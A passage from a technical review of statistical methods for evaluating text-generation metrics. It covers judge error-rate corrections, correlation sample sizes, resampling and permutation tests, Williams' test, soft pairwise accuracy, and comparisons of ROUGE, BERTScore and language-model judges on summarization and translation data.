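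$$\text{share of good outputs} = \frac{m-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.78-0.30}{0.90-0.30} = 0.80.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) arrive at the same formula and base a theory of sample sizes on it.

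Dividing by $a - b$ also magnifies the chance variation in $m$. The judge above has $a - b = 0.6$, but a metric that is right 60% of the time on both good and bad outputs has $a - b = 0.2$. Dividing by 0.2 makes the noise five times larger, so it takes roughly 25 metric verdicts to match one human verdict. At 52% accuracy, it takes roughly 600.

Von Däniken and colleagues calculated the smallest gap between two systems that is statistically significant when a researcher mixes human verdicts with those of a metric that is right 70% of the time. The gaps are in percentage points of good outputs, and the numbers of verdicts are per system:

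| Human verdicts | No metric verdicts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The table makes metrics look better than they usually are. Its figures match a calculation in which the metric's error rates are known exactly, but in practice researchers estimate them from human verdicts. The gaps are also only just large enough to be significant, and would have to be about 43% larger to give 80% power.

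Real metrics added little when von Däniken and colleagues tested them on English-to-German translations from WMT 2021, counting a translation as good only if professional annotators found no errors in it. BLEURT's verdicts were correct about 60% of the time and BLEU's about 52%. With 100 human verdicts per system, the smallest significant gap between systems was 13.1 points. Adding 1,000 BLEU verdicts lowered it to 13.0, and adding 1,000 BLEURT verdicts lowered it to 11.2. Even a billion BLEU verdicts would not have helped much, because the metric's error rates would still be uncertain. The researchers estimated those rates from all 527 human verdicts per system, so even the scenario with 100 human verdicts depended on the full set.

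The same pattern appeared in a dataset of chatbot conversations. With 100 human verdicts on each chatbot, the probability that Blenderbot was better than Lost in Conversation was 88.2%. Adding 10,000 verdicts from the metric USR raised it to 88.9%, still short of the 97.5% needed for significance. With about 600 human verdicts on each chatbot, the probability was 99.9%.

The correction is riskier for comparing systems than for scoring one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a calibration may not hold equally well for different models. Suppose 80% of both A's and B's summaries are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones. B's bad summaries are more fluent, so the judge passes 50% of them, compared with 30% of A's. The judge then passes 82% of B's summaries. Correcting this with A's error rates gives 87%, a false lead of 7 points for B. Von Däniken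 and colleagues found that most trained metrics had different error rates for different translation systems, so they estimated the rates separately for each one.

The prediction-powered estimator avoids this problem because its correction comes from human ratings of the same two systems' outputs. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when the error rates come from an earlier study and nobody has rated the new systems. This is also when a change in the error rates is hardest to notice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this by letting the judge's error rates vary between groups of outputs.

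A developer may only need to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. For this case, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit rather than the judge's verdicts. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge flags 80% of real failures and 5% of good outputs. The judge would then flag 0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.10 = 12.5% of the outputs from a system exactly at the limit, so the test is whether the judge flags significantly fewer than 12.5%.

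### When the judge is no better than the system

The strongest systems are hard to grade because the available judges may be no more accurate than the systems themselves. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue that adding such an LLM judge helps no more than doubling the human-labeled data would.

Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge saves the most human labels if it catches all 10 wrong answers and its 10 mistakes are all false alarms on correct ones. Even then, half of its flags are wrong, and the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44. The judge therefore saves at most 44% of the human labels, which is equivalent to having 1.8 times as many. If the system and the judge are both right 99% of the time, the multiplier is at most 1.98, and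 this maximum approaches 2 as both get more accurate.

A judge that is more accurate than the system can exceed this limit, but high accuracy does not guarantee that a judge saves labels. If 80% of a system's answers are correct, a judge that passes every answer is right 80% of the time but saves no labels. The judge in the earlier example, which passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, is right 86% of the time on such a system and saves about 34% of the labels. For comparing two translation systems, the best saving ratio that Gao and colleagues found, 0.186, is equivalent to having 1.23 times as many human judgments.

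## Testing whether one metric is better than another

The usual evidence for choosing one metric over another is that its scores correlate more strongly with human ratings. The difference between the two correlations is estimated from a sample, and that sample is often much smaller than it looks.

### From tables of scores to a correlation

Suppose that N summarizers each summarize the same M articles and that people rate every summary. The ratings form a table with a row for each system and a column for each article. ROUGE and BERTScore each fill another table of the same shape. If $x_{ij}$ is a metric's score for system $i$ on article $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the human rating, and bars denote averages over articles, there are two common ways to compare the tables:

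$$r_{\text{sys}} = \operatorname{corr}_i\left(\bar x_i,\ \bar z_i\right), \qquad r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\operatorname{corr}_i\left(x_{ij},\ z_{ij}\right).$$

The system-level correlation averages each system's scores, then correlates the N pairs of averages. The summary-level correlation compares the systems on one article at a time and averages the M results. A metric can do well at the system level and badly on single texts. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics*, notes that BLEU's correlation with human judgments is above 0.9 across systems translating into English, but below 0.5 across single segments.

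The correlation can be Pearson's r, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, or Spearman's ρ, which does the same for ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of system pairs that the metric orders as people do, minus the share it orders the opposite way. In the earlier example with ten summarizers, ROUGE ordered 30 of the 45 pairs correctly and BERTScore 33, so their τ values are 0.33 and 0.47.

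For a system-level correlation, the sample size is the number of systems. Rating more articles makes each system's data point more accurate but adds no new points. Translation data typically has 10 to 15 systems per language pair, according to Mathur and colleagues, and three well-known summarization datasets have 16, 25 and 58. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) had three systems per language, and sensibly treats its ρ values of 1.0 and 0.5 only as descriptions of rank agreement. Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a metric that ranked them at random would reach a ρ of 0.5 or more half the time.

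Wei advises using at least five systems, the fewest that can show a correlation significantly different from zero. For rank correlations, a perfect ranking of four systems has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, while a perfect ranking of five has 2/120, or 0.017. But a correlation different from zero is a very weak requirement, and five systems provide almost no evidence about which of two metrics is better.

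The Fisher transformation, the textbook method for Pearson's r, shows how slowly the uncertainty falls. It computes $\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm 1.96/\sqrt{N-3}$ and converts both ends back with the tanh function. For an observed correlation of 0.6:

| Systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.15 to 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| 58 | 0.40 to 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 |

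### Resampling rows, columns or both

The Fisher interval assumes normally distributed scores, which summarization data often violates. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, replaced it with the bootstrap and used permutation tests to compare metrics. A table of scores can be resampled in more than one way, and the choice determines what the result is supposed to apply to:

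| Resampling unit | Bootstrap | Permutation test | Intended scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Redraws rows | Swaps a system's whole row between the two metrics | New systems, same articles |
| Inputs | Redraws columns | Swaps an article's whole column | Same systems, new articles |
| Both | Redraws rows and columns | Swaps the two scores of each summary separately | New systems, new articles |

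The bootstrap recomputes the correlation on each resampled table. The permutation test uses the observed gap between the two metrics' correlations with human judgments. It first puts both metrics on a common scale, because ROUGE and BERTScore have different ranges. It then swaps scores between them at random, as the earlier test did with two systems' outputs. The three versions of the test toss one coin per system, per article, or per system-article pair to decide the swaps, which means 16, 100 or 1,600 tosses for 16 systems and 100 articles.

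### How often the intervals held up

Deutsch and colleagues checked the intervals by splitting the systems and the articles at random into halves. They computed a 95% interval for the correlation between QAEval and human ratings from one half of each, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The table gives the share of 1,000 splits in which it did, at the system level:

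| Method | TAC 2008 (58 systems) | SummEval (16) | REALSumm (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Bootstrap, inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap, systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap, both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured ROUGE thresholds on TAC 2008, a dataset from the Text Analysis Conference. SummEval and REALSumm contain rated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

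Deutsch and colleagues take 95% as the ideal and recommend redrawing both systems and inputs. That target is too high for this check. The interval is built to contain the true correlation, but the correlation in the other half is an estimate with an error of its own. If the two errors are normal and equally large, their difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one. A correct interval then contains the other half's result with probability

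$$P\left(|Z| < 1.96/\sqrt{2}\right) \approx 83\%.$$

By this standard, redrawing only systems gave intervals close to the right width, while redrawing both systems and inputs gave intervals that were too wide on SummEval and REALSumm. The wide intervals are still useful for predicting what a second study of the same size would find. Redrawing only inputs gave intervals that were too narrow by either standard, so most of the uncertainty in these correlations comes from which systems happened to be in the dataset.

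### Which test detects a worse metric

Measuring a test's power requires a pair of metrics in which one is known to be worse. Deutsch and colleagues made the worse metric by computing ROUGE-1 on a random fraction of each summary's words. They ran each test 1,000 times on the SummEval ratings and counted how often it identified the full ROUGE-1 as better. The permutation test that swaps the two metrics' scores separately for each summary had the highest power at every fraction. At the system level, the bootstrap that resamples both systems and inputs had almost no power, and neither did Williams' test, which is popular in translation research.

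These results led Deutsch and colleagues to recommend the permutation test, but its advantage in this experiment is hard to interpret. Dropping random words adds noise to each summary's score, but averaging the scores over 100 articles cancels much of that noise. The degraded metric may therefore have been nearly as good as ROUGE-1 at the system level, leaving little difference to detect.

The recommended test also shares a weakness with the test Clark and colleagues used for repeated training runs. As the number of articles grows, each shuffled table contains about half of each metric's scores for every system, so the shuffled gaps shrink toward zero even if there are only 16 systems. With enough articles, the difference between almost any two metrics would be significant, even if it exists only for these 16 systems. Deutsch and colleagues expect the result to carry over to new systems,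 but for this reason it may not. Their simulation measured power but not the Type I error rate, so it cannot settle the question.

Swapping whole rows avoids the problem because the gap between the metrics after shuffling then depends on how they differ from system to system. Researchers who want to claim that a metric is better on future systems should prefer this version and expect fewer significant results.

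### Williams' test

When two metrics are evaluated on the same systems, their correlations with human ratings are dependent, because both use the same ratings and the metrics' scores usually correlate with each other. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, therefore introduced Williams's 1959 test to machine translation research. They warn against testing each metric's correlation against zero instead, because one correlation can be significant and the other not even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

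Let $r_{13}$ and $r_{23}$ be the two metrics' Pearson correlations with people, $r_{12}$ the correlation between the metrics, and $n$ the number of systems. The test statistic has $n-3$ degrees of freedom:

$$t = \frac{(r_{13}-r_{23})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{13}+r_{23})^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}},$$

$$K = 1-r_{12}^2-r_{13}^2-r_{23}^2+2r_{12}r_{13}r_{23}.$$

The quantity K is close to zero when the three sets of scores are nearly redundant, and a small K makes t large. Here are three invented comparisons on 16 systems, all with a gap of 0.10 between the metrics:

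| Correlations with people | Correlation between metrics | t | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.98 | 0.03 |

The second row shows why Graham and Baldwin advise against ranking metrics by how many others they significantly beat. A metric that resembles many others is tested with more power, so it has more significant wins.

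The third row shows why the test works better on translation. A correlation estimated from a sample varies less when it is close to 1, with a standard error of roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$. With 16 systems, the standard error is about 0.16 for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.05 for 0.9. In the German-to-English data of WMT 2019, the metrics' system-level correlations with human judgments averaged 0.9, and Williams' test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, about what ROUGE-1 had in their simulation, the test found only 3.

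The near-zero power on summaries is therefore largely due to small sample sizes. The gap in the first row of the table would become significant with about 60 systems, and 80% power would require about 130. None of the three summarization datasets has that many. These estimates assume a random sample of systems with normally distributed scores.

Even on translation, the test often finds no significant difference between metrics. Graham and Baldwin applied it to seven language pairs from WMT 2012. The share of metric pairs that differed significantly ranged from 3% for Czech to English to 82% for English to French, and no metric significantly outperformed BLEU on all seven. At WMT 2017, Wei notes, nine metrics shared first place for Chinese to English because no other metric significantly beat any of them. *DiffScore* (2026) still uses the test, applying it to Kendall correlations over single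 segments, although Williams derived the formula for Pearson's r.

### Pairwise accuracy and its soft version

When there are few systems, one very bad system can also determine Pearson's r. Almost any metric gives such a system a low score, which raises the correlation. Mathur and colleagues found two outliers among the 22 English-to-German systems of WMT 2019. Removing them lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81 and that of YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source sentence, from 0.92 to −0.01. Correlations on small groups of similar systems are no more reliable. For German to English, BLEU ordered the systems ranked second to fifth exactly as people did, but its correlation with human scores on the top four was −1.

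WMT's organizers have changed their criterion several times in response to such problems. They used Spearman's ρ until 2013 and Pearson's r from 2014 to 2020, and adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. This is the agreement rate that Kocmi and colleagues had calculated on Microsoft's data, the share of system pairs that a metric orders as people do. If there are no ties, it is Kendall's τ on another scale:

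$$\text{PA} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}.$$

ROUGE orders 30 of the 45 pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 0.67. Outliers have limited influence, because a terrible system counts for no more in each pair than a slightly worse one. The drawback is that a near-tie also counts as much as a large difference. If people rate two systems 80.1 and 80.0, a metric gains or loses a full pair on a difference that may be due to chance.

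Pairwise accuracy also has few possible values. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so accuracy can take only 92 values, and only the upper half of these is useful because metrics generally beat chance. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) found only 11 different accuracies among 21 metrics on the WMT 2022 English-to-German data, with five metrics tied at one value.

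Their remedy, soft pairwise accuracy, replaces each right-or-wrong verdict with a comparison of p-values. For every pair of systems, a paired permutation test gives a one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that system $i$ is better than system $j$, once from the human ratings and once from the metric. A value near 0 means strong evidence for $i$, a value near 1 strong evidence for $j$, and 0.5 no difference. Averaged over all pairs of N systems, the score is

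$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \left|p^{\text{human}}_{ij} - p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\right|\right).$$

The difference from ordinary pairwise accuracy shows up when either side is unsure:

| Human p | Metric p | Credit under PA | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.48 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

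When Thompson and colleagues removed systems at random, soft pairwise accuracy kept the ranking of metrics more stable than pairwise accuracy did for every language pair they tried. It also had narrower confidence intervals and, on average across six datasets, showed significant differences between 31% more pairs of metrics. WMT made it the official system-level criterion in 2024, and *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) uses it as its main criterion.

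The third row of the table is debatable. A p-value of 0.45 from human ratings may mean that the systems are equally good, or that there were too few ratings to tell them apart. In the second case, soft pairwise accuracy penalizes a precise metric for correctly detecting a difference. The score also depends on the size of the test set. With enough rated segments, nearly every p-value moves to 0 or 1 and the soft score becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy. Gao and colleagues call the soft score a heuristic because p-values are neither effect sizes nor calibrated probabilities.

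### How many metrics each criterion separates

Gao and colleagues counted how many pairs of metrics differ significantly under each criterion on their six WMT datasets. They used the permutation test that swaps whole inputs, at the 0.05 level:

| Dataset | Systems | Pairs of metrics | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 14 | 465 | 355 | 284 | 196 | 306 |
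| English to Russian, 2022 | 15 | 435 | 354 | 289 | 270 | 314 |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 14 | 465 | 402 | 348 | 315 | 358 |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 15 | 561 | 493 | 423 | 409 | 440 |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 17 | 595 | 389 | 266 | 272 | 338 |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 11 | 300 | 234 | 208 | 197 | 225 |

Soft pairwise accuracy separates more pairs of metrics than Kendall's τ on every dataset. Pearson's r separates more than either, and the saving ratio separates more still. On the English-to-German data, which has 31 metrics, testing with τ finds a significant difference for fewer than half of the pairs, while testing with r finds one for three quarters.

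These counts measure how sensitive the tests are, not whether their results are correct. A test using Pearson's r may find a difference between two metrics because they score a single outlier system differently. The tests also keep the systems fixed, so the 355 significant differences should persist with new sentences from the same 14 systems. It is unknown how many would persist with 14 other systems, but the coverage experiment suggests considerably fewer. With 465 tests at the 0.05 level, we would expect about 23 significant results even if all the metrics were equally good.

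The pattern extends beyond translation. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 32 metrics on 30 datasets covering summaries, stories, dialogue, translation and text generated from data. Pearson's r separated metrics better than Spearman's ρ, which did better than Kendall's τ. Of the ways to group the scores, averaging over inputs first, as a system-level correlation does, separated metrics least well. Putting all the systems' outputs into one list before correlating separated them best. This gives many more data points than there are systems, but a metric also gets credit for recognizing which inputs are difficult, which doesn't help in choosing between two systems.

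### What more systems and more inputs buy

More inputs reduce the noise in each system's average. Suppose the systems' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the ratings of each system's summaries have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 100 rated articles, each system's average human rating has a standard error of 0.08. A metric that reproduced the true averages exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.93 with the measured ones. With 400 articles, the correlation would be about 0.98.

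Metric scores are cheap, so researchers can run the metric on the whole test set even if people have rated only a small part of it. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, did this with the 11,490 test articles of the CNN and Daily Mail collection, of which people had rated summaries for 100. The variance of the metric averages fell by about 99%. The 95% intervals for the correlation with human ratings narrowed by very different amounts, depending on what the bootstrap redrew:

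| Bootstrap | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 51% narrower | 16% narrower |
| Both | 14% narrower | 12% narrower |
| Systems only | 1% narrower | 6% narrower |

The large gain applies only to claims about the same 16 or 25 systems. For new systems, using more than a hundred times as many metric scores improved precision by about an eighth. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human ratings. Two rankings of the systems based on different samples of 100 rated articles agreed with a Kendall's τ of only 0.8 to 0.85.

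Evaluating more systems reduces the larger source of uncertainty, which is the choice of systems. When both systems and inputs were resampled, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2's τ was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008's 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval's 16. The SummEval interval corresponds to ROUGE-2 ordering between 45% and 92% of system pairs the way people do.

Wei recommends testing metrics on a mix of baselines and strong systems built in different ways, plus a few variants of one system, such as versions trained on parts of the data. The variants are worth including because researchers often compare such versions in practice. But their scores depend on one another, as those of sentences from the same article do, so ten versions of one summarizer provide much less information than ten independent systems.

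The systems should also be as close in quality as the systems the metric will be used to compare. On SummEval, BERTScore's τ was 0.77 across all 120 pairs of systems and 0.42 across the 24 pairs with the closest BERTScores. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from so few pairs. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that human raters for future datasets directly compare similar systems instead of scoring many systems of very different quality.

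## ROUGE, BERTScore and question-answering metrics compared

Deutsch and colleagues calculated in 2021 that ROUGE-2 may misorder from 9% to 54% of SummEval's system pairs, because the confidence interval for its Kendall's τ is wide (−0.09 to 0.84). They doubt that the true rate is near either extreme, since few of the bootstrap results fall there. On TAC 2008, which has more systems, the range is 13% to 26%.

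The confidence intervals of nearly all the metrics tested overlap, but a paired test can still find differences between metrics because they are evaluated on the same systems against the same human ratings.

### Test results on three datasets

In the same 2021 paper, Deutsch and colleagues compared ten families of metrics using Pearson's r and the permutation test that swaps each summary's scores separately. At the system level, QAEval and BERTScore performed best on TAC 2008 and SummEval. The test found no significant difference between them, though QAEval beat more of the other metrics on TAC 2008. At the summary level, BERTScore beat every other metric. No other metric consistently beat all the variants of ROUGE.

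QAEval's lead over ROUGE-2 on TAC 2008 disappeared when a rank correlation replaced Pearson's r, so it may depend on a few systems with extreme scores. Two of the paper's three authors also helped create QAEval, so an independent replication would be useful. The test can give a significant result for a difference that exists only among the systems in the dataset, so it is safest to apply these wins only to those 58 and 16 systems.

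The results were different on the third dataset, REALSumm. The ROUGE variants did well there, and S3, a learned combination of features that include ROUGE scores, beat most of the other metrics. REALSumm and SummEval both contain summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the kind of text can't explain the reversal.

Deutsch and colleagues point to how the two datasets chose their summaries. SummEval's creators drew them uniformly at random, while REALSumm's creators stratified them by automatic metric scores, which gives a wider mix of good and bad summaries. A wider mix raises correlations even for the same metric. If a metric's score is true quality plus an error whose standard deviation is 1.7 times that of quality, its correlation with true quality is about 0.51. Doubling the spread of quality with the same error raises the correlation to 0.76. When quality differences are that large,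 counting shared words is often enough to find them, and a more elaborate metric has less room to do better.

This better explains why REALSumm's correlations are higher across metrics than why ROUGE in particular gains. The human scores may matter as much. SummEval's raters judged relevance, while REALSumm uses the Lightweight Pyramid method, in which crowd workers check which facts from a reference summary appear in the system's summary. On REALSumm, the 2021 paper used ROUGE recall, which measures the share of the reference's words that reappear in the system's summary. A human score and a metric that both measure coverage of a reference are likely to agree. The paper does not establish how much of the reversal comes from the summaries and how much from the annotation.

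### Opposite rankings on SummEval

Wei and Jia also used SummEval in 2021 and found ROUGE slightly ahead of BERTScore. They compared 17 systems, which form 136 pairs, and split each metric's error as they had for translation:

| Metric | Observed error | From noise | From bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.296 | −0.006 | 0.294 | 0.008 |
| METEOR | 0.296 | 0.004 | 0.287 | 0.005 |
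| ROUGE-WE | 0.317 | 0.007 | 0.301 | 0.008 |
| BERTScore | 0.330 | −0.004 | 0.338 | −0.004 |
| SUPERT | 0.390 | 0.000 | 0.382 | 0.008 |

ROUGE-WE is a version of ROUGE that matches similar words, and SUPERT needs no reference summary. Almost all the error is bias, so scoring more summaries would not help. BERTScore's bias is larger than its total error because random variation sometimes corrects its wrong rankings of systems. Its error on translation was 0.102, less than a third of its error on summarization.

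No metric came close to the experts, even with the fewest expert judgments Wei and Jia allowed. They report ROUGE's error without noise or variance inconsistently, as 0.221 in an appendix and 0.294 in the main table, but both are far worse than the experts' error.

The gap between ROUGE and BERTScore is 0.034, or about five pairs out of 136. Even if the metrics disagreed on only those five pairs and the pairs were independent, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06, so this is weak evidence that ROUGE is better. The result still conflicts sharply with the 2022 follow-up by Deutsch and colleagues, where τ on SummEval was 0.77 for BERTScore and 0.45 for ROUGE-1, corresponding to errors of about 11% and 27%. ROUGE's error is much the same in both studies, but BERTScore's is three times as high here as in the follow-up.

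The studies used the same collection of summaries but differed in most other ways. Wei and Jia averaged the expert ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, while the other group used relevance alone. Wei and Jia also used ROUGE-4, which counts four-word sequences, scored each summary against up to 11 references, and included one more system. That system takes part in 16 pairs. If BERTScore had misordered all of them, its error would have risen from 11% to only about 22%, so the extra system can't be the whole explanation.

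The criteria and the references are more plausible explanations for the difference between the two 2021 analyses. *References Matter* (2025) measured correlations on SummEval with a varying number of references. For single summaries, BERTScore had the highest correlation on every criterion except consistency, where METEOR and ROUGE did better. If the 17 systems differ more in consistency than in relevance, consistency will dominate the average rating and BERTScore's correlation with it will fall. The number of references also changed the ranking of the metrics. BLEURT did worse than ROUGE with one reference but overtook the word-overlap metrics with more. Nobody has rerun the two 2021 analyses with one choice changed at a time, so how much each choice contributes is unknown. The claim that BERTScore is better than ROUGE on SummEval is incomplete without the criterion, the ROUGE variant and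 the number of references.

### Agreement on significant differences

Another way to judge a metric is to test the same pair of systems twice, once on human scores and once on metric scores, and see whether the conclusions match. *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization* (Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues, 2012) did this with the signed-rank test for every pair of systems in the Text Analysis Conference from 2008 to 2011. Assessors there gave summaries two kinds of score. For the Pyramid score, they list the pieces of content in four reference summaries, weight each piece by how many references contain it, and add up the weights of the pieces found in the system's summary. For responsiveness, they rate how well the summary meets a stated information need.

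ROUGE-2 found 91% of the significant Pyramid differences and 88% of the significant responsiveness differences. It found a significant difference in the opposite direction from people in fewer than 0.5% of comparisons. But where people found no significant difference, ROUGE-2 found one 32% of the time for Pyramid and 40% for responsiveness. As with BERTScore on translations, these extra differences are probably partly real ones that people missed and partly bias. ROUGE-2 was best at separating programs from each other, but ROUGE-1 was better at separating programs from human writers.

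Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Automatic Content Evaluation of News Summaries*, repeated the exercise on the same competitions but kept only the top 30 systems in each task. They also included the update summaries, written for readers who already know the earlier news. The results for ROUGE-2 were much worse:

| Study | Systems | Same system ahead (Pyramid / responsiveness) | Same verdict on significance (Pyramid / responsiveness) |
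|---|---|---|---|
| Owczarzak and colleagues | All, 43 to 58 a year | 89% / 83% | 81% / 75% |
| Rankel and colleagues | Top 30 | 69% / 63% | 68% / 64% |

When the weak systems were excluded, ROUGE-2 ranked the wrong system higher in about one comparison in three. ROUGE-1, the most widely reported variant, produced too many significant differences, and only 24% of them matched a significant difference in responsiveness. The rarely used ROUGE-4 had the highest agreement on significance, at 73% for responsiveness and 74% for Pyramid. Rankel and colleagues took this as support for testing significance and for using longer word sequences.

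People found a significant difference in only 19% of the pairs for responsiveness and 27% for Pyramid, so a metric that never declared a significant difference would agree with them on 81% and 73% of the pairs. ROUGE-4 does worse than this on responsiveness and barely better on Pyramid. In 2011, the responsiveness ratings showed 5 significant differences among the 435 pairs in one task and 11 in the other, although about 22 would be expected by chance if all 30 systems were equal. The human ratings had very little power that year, so a metric's disagreement with them is weak evidence about its quality.

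Rankel and colleagues also tried declaring a difference only when ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-4 and ROUGE-BE (which compares grammatical relations) were all significant. On the Pyramid data for 2008 to 2010, 77% of the differences found this way were also significant in the human evaluation, compared with 53% for ROUGE-2 alone. But the rule found only 36% of the differences that were significant in the human evaluation, while ROUGE-2 found 69%. Rankel and colleagues report the best "balanced accuracy" for the combination, 76% against 68% for ROUGE-2. They appear to have averaged the share of "significant" verdicts that were right and the share of "not significant" verdicts that were right. Balanced accuracy usually averages the share of real differences found and the share of non-differences recognized, and by that definition the published numbers give about 65% for the combination and 70% for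 ROUGE-2. The combination suits a researcher who mainly wants to avoid false claims of improvement, but it isn't more accurate overall.

### Systems with close scores

Excluding the weak systems lowered ROUGE's agreement with human scores because it removed the pairs that were easiest to rank. Owczarzak and colleagues found that when two systems were less than 1.3 ROUGE-2 points apart, ROUGE-2 picked the wrong one about half the time. When the gap was above 4 points, it always agreed with the human scores.

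Ten years later, Deutsch and colleagues showed the same thing on newer systems. They surveyed 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 that proposed a new summarizer for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The gap between the best two models averaged 0.49 ROUGE-1 points and ranged from 0.12 to 1.28. They then recalculated the correlation using only pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart:

| Dataset | ROUGE-1, all pairs | ROUGE-1, pairs under 0.5 points apart |
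|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Most of ROUGE's fairly high overall correlation with human judgments comes from pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores differ by several points, and papers rarely report gaps that large. Scoring the full test set narrows the correlation's confidence intervals, but it doesn't make the correlation more representative of the smaller gaps papers usually report.

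The near-zero values are very uncertain. On SummEval, 24 pairs were less than 0.5 points apart, and a τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 33% to 74%. BERTScore's τ of 0.42 means that it ordered 17 of its own 24 closest pairs correctly. Getting four more right on a different set of pairs doesn't establish that BERTScore is better at close comparisons.

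Noise in the human ratings also pushes these correlations toward zero. Suppose the ratings order 70% of the close pairs correctly and a metric orders 75% correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of the pairs, so τ is only 0.2. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few pairs and perhaps too few judgments for a firm conclusion. They also note that because ROUGE correlates positively with human ratings over all pairs, gains accumulated over several years probably reflect better summaries, even though a single half-point gain is almost no evidence of improvement.

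### Other texts and newer systems

The results so far concern news, while *OpinSummEval* (Shen and Wan, 2023) covers summaries of customer reviews from Yelp. It compares 26 metrics with two annotators' ratings of 14 systems. At the system level, ROUGE-1's τ was negative on all four criteria, from −0.29 for whether the summary reflects the reviewers' sentiments to −0.02 for readability. The recall version of BERTScore ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. With 14 systems, τ has to reach about 0.4 to differ significantly from zero, and BERTScore reached that level only on readability. The published p-values come from tests of each metric's τ against zero, so they are not evidence that BERTScore beats ROUGE.

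Systems built on large language models create a further problem for ROUGE. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which people clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older models trained on reference summaries, although GPT-3 had much lower ROUGE scores. This bias favors the older models, so it doesn't cancel when the two kinds of system are compared. *References Matter* reports that correlations with human judgments were also generally lower on GUMSum, which contains summaries by large language models, than on SummEval, whose systems predate them.

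### Language-model judges

Several recent studies compare language-model judges with older metrics, and most favor the judges. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) compared metrics with human ratings of how well a summary covers the arguments in a debate. The best conventional metric, BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, while a language-model judge reached 0.77. The judge's figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the highest across several settings of the judge's randomness, but choosing the best setting is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.37.

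Nguyen and colleagues evaluated 14 metrics and several judges on seven datasets from five domains, including patents and long scientific papers. ROUGE and BLEU had weak or negative correlations with human ratings, and the judges did much better, especially on writing quality. They compared each summary with its source document instead of a reference summary, which is not how ROUGE is normally computed. The result therefore shows that copying words from the source is a poor sign of quality, but it is weaker evidence about ROUGE computed against a good reference.

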